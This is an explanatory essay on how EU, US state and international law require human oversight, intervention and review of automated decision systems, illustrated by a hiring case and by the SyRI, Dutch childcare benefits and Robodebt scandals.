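# Human Oversight and Human Review in AI Law: What the Human-Centred Principle Requires

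## The laws that require a human, and the basic terms

In laws on artificial intelligence, human oversight means that people watch over an AI system while it is in use and can understand, correct or stop it. It is one of several ways a law can keep a person in a process that software could otherwise run alone. The European Union, California and Colorado have written such requirements into binding law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, has put related recommendations into voluntary guidance. The decisions at stake include who gets a job, a loan, a flat, a university place or medical treatment.

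Most of these texts deal with software that takes in data about a person and produces a score, rank, category or recommendation, which somebody then uses to decide something about that person. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 statute on such software, lists "predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings, scores" among the outputs it covers. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) similarly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that scores credit or ranks CVs fits this description. A chatbot that answers customers' questions mostly does not. The Colorado statute excludes such a chatbot as long as nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions about people and its usage policy forbids using its output in those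 decisions.

Colorado and California both call the software they regulate automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, though they define it differently. In both states, whether the law applies depends on what people use the software for. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can fall within Colorado's act when an employer has it score applicants, and outside the act when a clerk uses it only to summarise their letters for a person to read. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed the words "artificial intelligence" from its regulations. One commenter worried that companies would then escape the rules by claiming that their algorithms were AI. The agency disagreed, because the regulations cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making.

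### Three points at which a law can place a person

A law can require human involvement in designing and running an AI system, in making individual decisions, or in reviewing those decisions afterwards. People often call all three "human in the loop", which obscures that a law can require one without the others.

Human oversight belongs to the design and running of the system. The people who do it deal with the system as a whole. They test it, set the score below which it turns people away, train the staff who use it, look at its results over weeks or months, and switch it off if something has gone wrong. Much of NIST's guidance concerns arrangements of this kind: the core of the framework, as NIST sets it out, calls for documented roles and responsibilities, training for personnel, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on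 AI from 2024, makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, meaning AI systems in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act is also an example of oversight without review. A high-risk hiring tool must have people able to oversee it while it is in use, yet nothing in the Act entitles a rejected applicant to have a person decide the case again. (The Act does provide a right to an explanation, but an employer can explain a decision without reopening it.)

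Human intervention means that a person steps into a particular case or halts the system. Halting the system overlaps with oversight, but a law can also provide only for stepping into individual cases, as the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) show. By default, a business must let people opt out before it uses automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to make a "significant decision" about them, meaning one on matters such as jobs, housing or credit. If someone opts out in advance, the business may not run that person's data through the tool and must decide in some other way. That will normally involve a person, because California counts software as ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

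A business may offer either this opt-out or a later appeal to a human reviewer, and need not offer both. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the rule the same way. California in effect treats intervention and review as substitutes and lets the business choose between them. Under some exceptions the business need not offer either, and one of these covers many hiring tools.

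Human review means that a person re-examines a decision after it has been made, with power to change it. Colorado's act is the clearest example of review without oversight. If software played a material part in a refusal or similarly bad outcome, the person affected may request a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The company must also give notices and explanations and keep records, but the act does not require it to have anyone watch the system while it runs or take part in the original decision. The software's developer must supply monitoring instructions where relevant, but the act does not require the company that receives them to monitor anything. A Colorado employer could let software reject every unsuccessful applicant without human involvement and still comply with the human review requirement, provided that a trained person with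 authority to reverse the result properly reconsidered the cases of those who asked.

The point at which a person steps in affects which mistakes they can catch. Suppose a tool wrongly marks down everyone with a gap in their employment history, sixty people lose out, and two complain. A reviewer can correct those two cases but may never learn of the other fifty-eight. Someone who compares results across all applicants has a fair chance of noticing the pattern. But that person, working from totals, is unlikely to notice that the software misread the date on one applicant's diploma, which a recruiter with the file open might see at once.

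### The hiring case

An employer advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications. A software tool scores each one from 0 to 100, and a recruiter sees the scores. The employer rejects an applicant who scored 41.

Such cases are ordinary, and the rule-makers plainly had them in mind. California's regulations use résumé-screening software as one of their examples. Colorado's act lists job applicants among the people it protects. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes employment, as the National Law Review notes in its account of the EU AI Act's new timetable.

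The difficulty is in the third sentence of the case, because "A recruiter sees the scores" could describe several different ways of working. She might read all 1,000 applications with the scores beside them. At five minutes each, that would take 83 hours, more than two weeks of full-time work, which the employer presumably bought the tool to avoid. She might sort the list by score, read the top fifty and send everyone else a standard refusal, so nobody would open the application that scored 41. Or she might open that application, see the score first and skim the rest for reasons to agree with it. Perhaps the employer has set a cut-off of 60 that she cannot change.

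All of these versions involve a person, but whether her involvement satisfies a given law depends on facts the description leaves out, such as whether she understood what the score measured and whether she could have invited the applicant to interview anyway.

The three terms apply at different points in the case. Oversight would be someone at the employer going through all 1,000 scores to see who does badly and why. Intervention would be the recruiter taking the application out of the reject pile before the refusal goes out. Review starts only once the applicant has received the refusal and objected to it. In hiring, the employer may have given the job to someone else by the time a second person has read the file and concluded that the score of 41 was far too low.

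Two companies are usually involved with the tool, and the laws divide the duties between them. Under the EU AI Act, the provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives "developers" and "users" as the plain equivalents. Colorado's law uses "developer" and "deployer". In the hiring case, the software vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The recruiter is neither, because she uses the tool on her employer's authority and the deployer's duties fall on the employer.

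This division affects what a human can do in practice. The vendor decides whether the screen shows any reasons for a score or only the number, and the employer decides whether the recruiter has five minutes for each application or twenty seconds. The recruiter needs both information and time, so neither the vendor nor the employer can make up for the other's neglect.

The EU and Colorado classify an employer that builds its own tool differently. Under the EU AI Act, the employer is both provider and deployer, because a company that puts a system into service under its own name counts as a provider even if it never sells it. In Colorado, the same employer is only a deployer, because the definition of a developer excludes those who build a tool for internal purposes and do not make it available to others for such decisions.

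### Whom the instruments bind, and from when

Five legal instruments matter most here. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which restricted decisions made by software alone for years before the EU drafted the AI Act.

| Instrument | Legal force | Whom it binds | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding EU law | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data, and those that process it for them | Applies since May 2018 |
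| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Nobody; it addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI | Published January 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding EU law | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU product-safety law |
| California's ADMT regulations | Binding state regulations | Businesses above a revenue or data threshold that use ADMT for significant decisions | 1 January 2027 |
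| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Binding state statute | Developers and deployers doing business in Colorado | Decisions made from 1 January 2027 |

As of early December 2026, the GDPR is the only one of the five laws that already requires companies to provide human involvement, and the only one whose requirements on this point courts have interpreted. For the others, we have the text, some official commentary, and whatever we can learn from research on how people behave when they supervise software.

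The EU's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Tools already on sale may stay exempt even after the new dates. According to Orrick, a system for one of the listed uses that is on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the duties only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. The amending regulation's preamble adds that one lawfully marketed unit exempts later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that first sells a scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer's hiring tool has no final deadline, but vendors update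 software so often that many tools will presumably lose the exemption before long.

California's regulations took effect in January 2026, but according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Colorado's act takes effect on the same day. It replaces a 2024 law on AI, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

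The two states' rules cover very different employers. California's apply only to companies that meet at least one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan gives as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. A charity with twelve staff that screens applicants with a scoring tool would very likely be subject to Colorado's rules but not California's.

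More than one of these laws can apply to the same rejection. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from narrow exceptions such as one that lets companies process sensitive data to detect bias, so an employer in Lyon will have to satisfy both. The Act also applies to the employer's American vendor, because Article 2 covers providers that place systems on the EU market wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the text). In Colorado, compliance with the new act is no defence to a claim under another law, including the state's law against discrimination. If an applicant with a score of 41 lives in an American state that has no such statute, usually none of the five instruments requires the employer to involve a person.

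## What the human-centred principle requires, and what human rights add

Many of these duties put into practice a more general idea that governments and companies usually call "human-centred" or "human-centric" AI. The term covers three separate claims: that AI should serve human ends such as health or prosperity, that it must not violate anyone's rights, and that people must keep control of it. A system can satisfy one of these and fail another, so it matters which claims a text makes and whether it states them as wishes or duties.

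### Three claims in the founding texts

In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The Recommendation contains all three claims but gives them unequal weight. Its first principle concerns ends, and states that people involved with AI should pursue "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet". Its second concerns rights, and lists dignity, autonomy, privacy, equality and labour rights among the values that organisations should respect when they develop or use AI. The Recommendation treats control as a means to the second principle. Organisations should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", in a manner appropriate to the context. On this wording, human oversight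 is one example of a way to protect rights, and an organisation that protected them just as well by other means could fairly say that it had followed the principle.

The OECD revised the text in 2024. The 2019 version had asked for a "capacity for human determination", under the heading "Human-centred values and fairness". The new heading refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and "human-centred" has moved into the body of the principle. The revision also added a call for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that endorse the principles, including the European Union. Endorsement creates a political commitment and an expectation that they will do their best, but no legal duty.

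The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an independent expert group wrote in 2019, put more weight on control. "Human agency and oversight" comes first among their seven requirements, ahead of safety, privacy and accountability. The group also distinguished three arrangements whose names have since spread widely:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
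- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it in operation.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

In the hiring case, a recruiter who can change the outcome for any of the 1,000 applicants is in the loop. An analyst who checks the pattern of scores every month is on the loop, and the managers who could decide to stop scoring applicants are in command. The expert group thought that in many cases putting a human in the loop was neither possible nor desirable. It proposed instead that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. None of the three arrangements gives a rejected applicant a review of her case. The Guidelines deal with redress separately,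 under accountability.

Article 1 of the EU AI Act brought this vocabulary into binding law, though only in a statement of purpose. The Act aims to improve the EU's internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. Article 1 therefore refers loosely to human ends and explicitly to rights, but not to human control, which appears later, in Article 14, and only for high-risk systems. The Act never defines "human-centric". Its preamble comes closest when it explains human agency and oversight as meaning that AI should be a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and works in a way that humans can appropriately control. A reader could easily conclude that these three things always go together.

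### Human rights as a test in steps

"Respect human rights" sounds as open-ended as "serve people", but courts have turned it into a series of questions. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It lets governments limit some rights, including the right to respect for private life in Article 8. (It allows no limits on a few others, such as the ban on torture.)

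A court first asks whether a measure interferes with the right. If it does, the measure must have a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them, and it must pursue a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that it answers a pressing social need, and proportionate, meaning that the gain justifies the intrusion and no milder measure would achieve the aim. If the measure fails any of these requirements, it violates the right.

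The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) applied this test to government software. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, helped Dutch authorities look for benefit and tax fraud. When municipalities, the tax administration or benefits agencies asked for a SyRI project, they pooled records from up to 17 categories, including work, tax, housing, debts and fines. A processing body replaced the names with codes and ran the records against a risk model, which gave points for each warning sign. One example in the legislative history was having several lock-up garages and registering multiple vehicles in a short time. If the points reached a cut-off, the processing body restored the names, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided who deserved investigation. The minister of social affairs then sent the agencies a "risk report"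 on each of these people, but the law did not require anyone to tell the people concerned.

Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about how seriously. The claimants, mainly civil rights groups, said that issuing a risk report was an automated decision of the kind the GDPR restricts. The court declined to decide whether it was. It held that a risk report still significantly affected the person, because agencies could use it for up to 20 months and it could stay in a register for two years without the person knowing.

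The court did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to serve as a legal basis, because the legislation failed at a later step anyway. The court accepted the aim, since nobody disputed that fighting fraud serves the country's economic wellbeing. On necessity, the claimants argued that SyRI projects had not produced results. The court rejected this argument, relying on the State's uncontested figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It did not require the State to establish beforehand that the tool worked. Under this lenient standard, a government can show necessity by pointing to the size of a problem, with little evidence that its software reduces it.

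SyRI failed on proportionality, mostly because of secrecy. The State refused to disclose the risk model or its warning signs, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. The court therefore could not check the State's assurance that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and a person named in a risk report would have struggled to contest it. No one could rule out that the model linked fraud with poverty or an immigration background, which was a real concern because the State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process, and no independent body examined a project before it began.

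The inspectorate's analysts checked for false positives and false negatives before the minister issued any report. The court found this human check insufficient because the analysts made their final selection out of public view and the people concerned never learned the result. The court did not reject human checks in general, and a documented check with notice to the person might have counted for more. But the State still had to show outsiders how the process worked, even though people were involved in it.

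The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect but left the general power to share data in place. It added that risk profiles alone do not violate Article 8, so a narrower and more transparent scheme could be lawful. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, which made the ruling final. It is one trial court's decision, and courts in other countries need not follow it.

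Unlike a general call for human-centred AI, the test puts the burden of explanation on the government. The State lost largely because it would not supply the information the court needed to find in its favour. The outcome did not depend on whether SyRI was "AI". The AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a SyRI as simple as the State described might fall outside the Act, but Article 8 would still apply. The Convention binds only states, however, so an applicant with a score of 41 cannot take a private employer to the European Court of Human Rights. Her rights apply against the employer through other laws, such as the GDPR and national rules against discrimination.

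### Human control without rights, and rights without human control

SyRI violated a right even though the court accepted its purpose and people checked its output. The Dutch childcare benefits affair illustrates the same problem and did people far more harm. Until 2019, the Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or ordered them to repay large sums. A small mistake, such as a missing signature, could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Many families fell deep into debt.

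The tax administration used a risk model to pick out applications for closer inspection. Officials then handled those applications by hand, requesting documents, stopping payments and sending the demands for repayment. According to Amnesty International, they received no information about why the model had scored an application as risky. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the administration had processed data on nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, including as an indicator in the risk model. That December, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month.

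By most definitions, humans were in that loop at several levels. They applied a harsh rule, as they understood it, to people the selection process had already marked as suspect. Another official with the same rule and the same file would probably have changed little. Parents needed a milder rule, a lawful way of selecting cases, and someone willing to believe their evidence.

An automatic grant is the reverse case. Since 2015, Austria has paid family allowance after many births without waiting for an application, because the authorities already hold the data they need. Suppose that software checks the birth register, confirms that the parents qualify and sends the money, and no official ever opens the file. The parents get the money they are entitled to sooner and with less paperwork. Processing their personal data still needs a legal basis, but it is hard to say who is harmed by the absence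 of an official. This holds only while the decision is in the family's favour. A family that the software misses may need a person to turn to, and so may one that is overpaid and later told to repay. The Dutch childcare benefit was paid as an advance that the tax administration settled afterwards, and much of the harm came at settlement.

An AI system can also fail to serve human ends while meeting the other requirements. For example, a hiring tool that ranks applicants no better than chance might discriminate against nobody and run under constant supervision, yet benefit only its vendor.

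Human control, then, does not guarantee that a system respects rights, and a system can sometimes do so without a person involved in each case. For legislators, a duty to involve a human therefore cannot replace rules on what data an authority may use, how it selects cases and what it must disclose. There may be other reasons to want a human decision-maker, such as dignity, but they need a separate argument.

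### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

The Council of Europe has also written a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council describes it as the first legally binding international treaty intended to make the use of AI fully consistent with human rights (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty sets out general obligations and leaves each country to choose the means. Article 7 requires countries to take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and Article 8 requires transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risks. Article 14, which is more concrete, requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations. People affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed, and to complain to a competent authority.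 SyRI would probably not have met that standard, because it gave people neither notice nor reasons.

Article 15 adds that where a system significantly affects human rights, those affected must have effective procedural safeguards, in accordance with the applicable law. The treaty's explanatory report gives human review of the decision, before or after it takes effect, as an example of such a safeguard. Human involvement is thus one way among others of protecting rights, roughly as it was for the OECD.

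The treaty covers public authorities and private companies that act on their behalf. For other private companies, each country must address the risks but may choose how, and it must declare its choice. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records differing declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". The EU will implement the principles and obligations through the AI Act, so companies in the EU should have few new duties. National defence falls outside the treaty, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

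As of early December 2026 the treaty was not in force. By late October it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but according to the Dutch Treaty Database only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect after the rest of that month and three more months have passed. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, which leaves 15 signatories as the likely source of those three. Even if enough of them had ratified in the first days of December, the treaty would not have taken effect before April 2027.

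Once it does, it will bind countries to make and keep suitable laws. It does not set up a court where individuals can complain, so someone with a grievance will still depend on national law or, if the complaint is against a state, on the older human rights convention.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A judgment such as the one on SyRI comes after people have already lived with the system for years. Article 27 of the EU AI Act tries to bring some of the same thinking forward, by requiring certain deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must cover:

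- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people whom it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must keep the assessment up to date and report the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The duty is one of the postponed high-risk rules, so it applies from 2 December 2027.

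Article 27 requires this assessment from only some organisations. It covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as education or health care, when they use AI systems for the listed high-risk purposes other than critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to score job applicants must carry out an assessment, and so must a bank that uses it to score borrowers. A private employer that provides no public services need not, even if it scores applicants with the same tool as the council.

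Article 27 requires deployers to describe risks and safeguards, but unlike the test the Hague court applied, it does not expressly require them to assess whether the system is necessary or whether something less intrusive would work. A benefits agency could complete every heading without considering either question. The GDPR partly fills this gap because its own impact assessment for risky uses of personal data must address necessity and proportionality, and Article 27 lets deployers build on that assessment.

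Deployers may also rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, which saves work, but the SyRI case is a reason for some caution. The Dutch State had carried out a single data protection assessment for the whole scheme, before the GDPR applied, and argued that individual projects did not need their own. The court would not accept this without an explanation from the State, and noted that there had been only five projects since the legislation took effect.

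### Whether the principle is too vague to bind

A vendor can call a hiring tool human-centred because it spares recruiters dull work, while a trade union can invoke the same principle to demand a ban on the tool. If both are using the term correctly, it is hard to see how anyone could breach the principle. The OECD text allows further latitude through qualifications such as "as appropriate" and "consistent with the state of the art".

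In *Algorithmic accountability*, the digital rights organisation Access Now raised a related worry about the EU expert group's reliance on ethics, warning that too much attention to ethics could distract from turning principles into enforceable law. Access Now argued that people can perhaps write off the breach of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights command respect in all circumstances. The claim about human rights is overstated, since governments may limit many rights if they can justify it. Still, the Guidelines' immediate successor gives the worry some support. By the European Commission's account, it was a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers, published in July 2020.

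Defenders of the principle can answer that it guides the interpretation of other rules. EU courts regularly read unclear provisions in the light of a law's purpose, and Article 1 of the AI Act makes human-centric AI and fundamental rights part of the Act's purpose. The Hague court used broad principles in this way in the SyRI judgment. It relied on transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation, all general principles of data protection, to decide what "necessary in a democratic society" required, and on that basis it disapplied legislation. Article 1 offers less help, however, because it also names the internal market and innovation, so a vendor's lawyer could cite the same sentence as the applicant's lawyer.

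The other answer to the critics is that legislators have used the principle to produce specific duties. An authority can check whether a bank carried out its impact assessment, but it could not check the bank's commitment to humanity. This is a good answer, but it leaves the critics partly right, because the duties bind only those whom the legislator chose. For example, a rejected applicant cannot use the word "human-centric" in Article 1 to demand an impact assessment from a private employer that Article 27 does not cover.

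The objection also has different force against each of the three claims. It is weakest against the claim about rights, because courts and a test for violations existed long before anyone applied that claim to AI. The claim about control had no such history and depends on how well legislators have described what an overseer must be able to do. The claim that AI should serve human ends has produced almost nothing that an individual could enforce. None of the laws discussed so far gives a person a right to complain that a lawful, well-supervised system does no good.

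## Why a person should decide: dignity, a hearing and someone to answer

Software can sometimes respect people's rights without a person involved in each case, so insisting on a human decision-maker requires a further reason. The usual one is that humans correct the machine's errors, and whether they do is a question for research. Three other arguments would keep some force even if the machine made fewer mistakes than people do: that judgement by software is degrading, that a fair decision needs someone who can listen, and that somebody must answer for the result.

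### Dignity and the French law of 1978

The dignity argument starts from the premise that nobody may treat a person merely as a thing, which is usually associated with Immanuel Kant and which few people reject. It adds the claim that a program judging a job applicant handles only data about her and sorts her much as it would sort parcels. If both are true, leaving the judgement to the program treats her as a thing, and someone who can recognise her as a person ought to judge her instead.

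*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) traces legal rules of this kind to France's data protection law of 1978. In 1974, the French press had reacted strongly to SAFARI, a government plan to use a single identifier across all public files. The prime minister stopped departments from linking more files without his permission, and the president gave a commission six months to propose safeguards. That commission, the Commission informatique et libertés (1975), found little actual harm so far. For instance, private agencies were already offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet use computerised files. The commission still thought it was time to act, because most safeguards would work only gradually. Its chapter on computing and democracy included a part on being able to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers.

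In its 1977–78 session, the French Sénat warned that a mass of disparate data could produce a stereotyped image of a person that did not match who he really was. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) translates Article 2 of the resulting law, which barred courts from basing any decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct" on automatic processing that describes someone's profile or personality. A second clause dealt with administrative decisions. The French rule was therefore about judging conduct and character, so a computer that only calculated a pension would probably not have broken it.

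The EU took up the idea in its 1995 data protection directive, the forerunner of the GDPR. In its first proposal, in 1990, the European Commission feared that people would lose their influence over institutions that judged them solely on their "data shadow". Its amended proposal of 1992 added that human decision-makers might defer to a seemingly objective result and abdicate their responsibilities. These reasons, as Bygrave quotes them, did not mention dignity, but he read a concern for it into them and suggested that being judged by a machine could in some circumstances be an insult serious enough to trigger the right.

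The argument from dignity rests on a weak premise, that software shows people less respect than a human decision-maker does. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts this. A woman claiming welfare may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps comes to despise her, which a program would not do. Huq also suspects that what seems dehumanising today will seem mundane to the next generation. He distrusts the word "dignity" itself, and cites a survey that found five different meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions.

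The best reply is based on what the decision takes into account, rather than on feelings. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and exclude the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, an employer who wants to know what an applicant would be like as a colleague gets a score calculated from dates and keywords, and treats it as the answer.

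This argument is more convincing, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that decisions need fuller consideration when someone's character or conduct is at stake. This is roughly where the French drew the line. A recruiter who rejects an applicant because of her score of 41, without opening the application, does the same thing as the software, whereas a program that pays family allowance based on a birth record does not.

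### A hearing for reasons that nobody foresaw

According to the hearing argument, a fair decision on a serious matter gives the person affected a chance to offer reasons. Some of those reasons will be ones the form's designers didn't anticipate. Offering them is pointless unless whoever decides can understand them and change the outcome. On this argument, a person has to listen because software takes in only the facts its designers chose.

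Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and could not get federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

The premise about what software can take in was reasonable for the scoring tools of 2020 but is now outdated. A language model can read a letter in which an applicant explains that she spent two years caring for her father, and raise her score accordingly. Like a recruiter, it may give the explanation too much or too little weight.

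Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on grounds that do not depend on what machines can do. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to judgement under the same process. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. Jurors who know this judge with a sense of "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict becomes an act of self-government among equals. On this view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can also be defendants. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023) adds that reversible roles make mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. It would keep human judges in some areas even if machines became better by every utilitarian measure.

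Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters only because it serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve by other means. Huq objects to the appeal to mercy because mercy is discretionary. Nobody is entitled to it, so it seems a poor basis for a right. A supporter of the appeal could answer that a defendant has no right to an acquittal either, but does have a right to a court that can acquit. That seems a good answer for criminal trials, but it does not carry over easily to hiring. A recruiter has presumably been turned down for jobs herself and may sympathise with applicants, but a company choosing its staff is not a case of citizens governing one another.

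In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, which is less demanding because it does not require a person to make the original decision. They model it on due process, the American constitutional guarantee whose core is notice and some kind of hearing. The employer could let software score all 1,000 applications and hear only from those who object. Applicants could still raise reasons nobody had foreseen, at a fraction of the cost of having a person decide every application.

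### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Huq rejects even this kind of hearing as a general right. He limits his argument to decisions by the state, and to tasks that suit software, with many similar cases, plenty of past data and something definite to predict. He would not use machines for decisions with a moral component, so his argument excludes most trials but still covers welfare eligibility and bail.

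For these, he argues, what matters is the total number of mistakes and how they fall across the population. Appeals come from people like Catherine Taylor, whom the machine wrongly refused, but also from people it correctly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors. A reviewer cannot easily tell the two groups apart. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines well-off parents who object to their children's deservedly low grades and get them raised. Undeserved successes like these harm others, because a benefit paid to someone who does not qualify could have gone to someone who does.

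Huq's main historical example is the US Supreme Court's 2005 decision to free federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

Many laws limit what a hearing can achieve by listing the facts that count. If a benefit depends only on age and income, no other reason can change the outcome, however moving it is and whoever hears it. Individual reviews also take time that could be spent testing the tool, where one correction might fix thousands of cases.

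Huq therefore proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He means that the tool should not rely on flawed training data, should meet common industry standards of performance, and should comply with due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, which requires only that predictions match what happens. For example, of the defendants to whom a calibrated tool gives a 30 per cent chance of missing their court date, about 30 per cent miss it. A tool that gave every defendant the average rate would meet that requirement. Huq calls his proposal tentative and leaves most of the detail to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the general idea that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

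Kaminski and Urban present their right to contest as an addition to rules for whole systems, and do not accept that one has to choose between the two. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that individual challenges can also reveal faults in the system. Huq prefers audits, but concedes that individual challenges may be of some use in diagnosing such faults.

A more serious problem is that the person affected could hardly ever use Huq's right. A rejected applicant may well know that the software has the wrong date for her diploma, but to find out whether the software is well calibrated, she would need results for thousands of other people. The SyRI case shows how reluctant an organisation can be to release such information. In practice she would have to depend on a regulator or a well-funded lawsuit.

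Huq also holds that an error is not in itself a wrong, and compares such errors to the wrongful convictions that any criminal justice system tolerates. But the comparison weakens his argument, because a wrongly convicted person can appeal, and no court would refuse to hear the appeal on the ground that its overall record was good.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a difficult case for both sides. To recover overpaid welfare, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

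Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If she did not respond, or could not find payslips from years before, the department could treat the average as her real income and demand money back. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies by hand, for example by asking employers for records.

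The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that the scheme's income averaging did not fit the legislation. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had already collected about A$751 million of that. The commission also heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

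Much of this supports the argument for a hearing. The woman in the example had a complete explanation, and an official who listened would have understood it within minutes. Her reason was not unusual, since irregular work is common among people who claim benefits.

But some people did get a hearing, and it did not stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the administrative tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. Those rulings cancelled individual debts but were not published. The department did not appeal to a court, where a defeat would have set a precedent, and it kept averaging until it conceded a test case in November 2019. Individual challenges did expose the systemic error, as Lawfare says they can, but the tribunal members had no power over the system.

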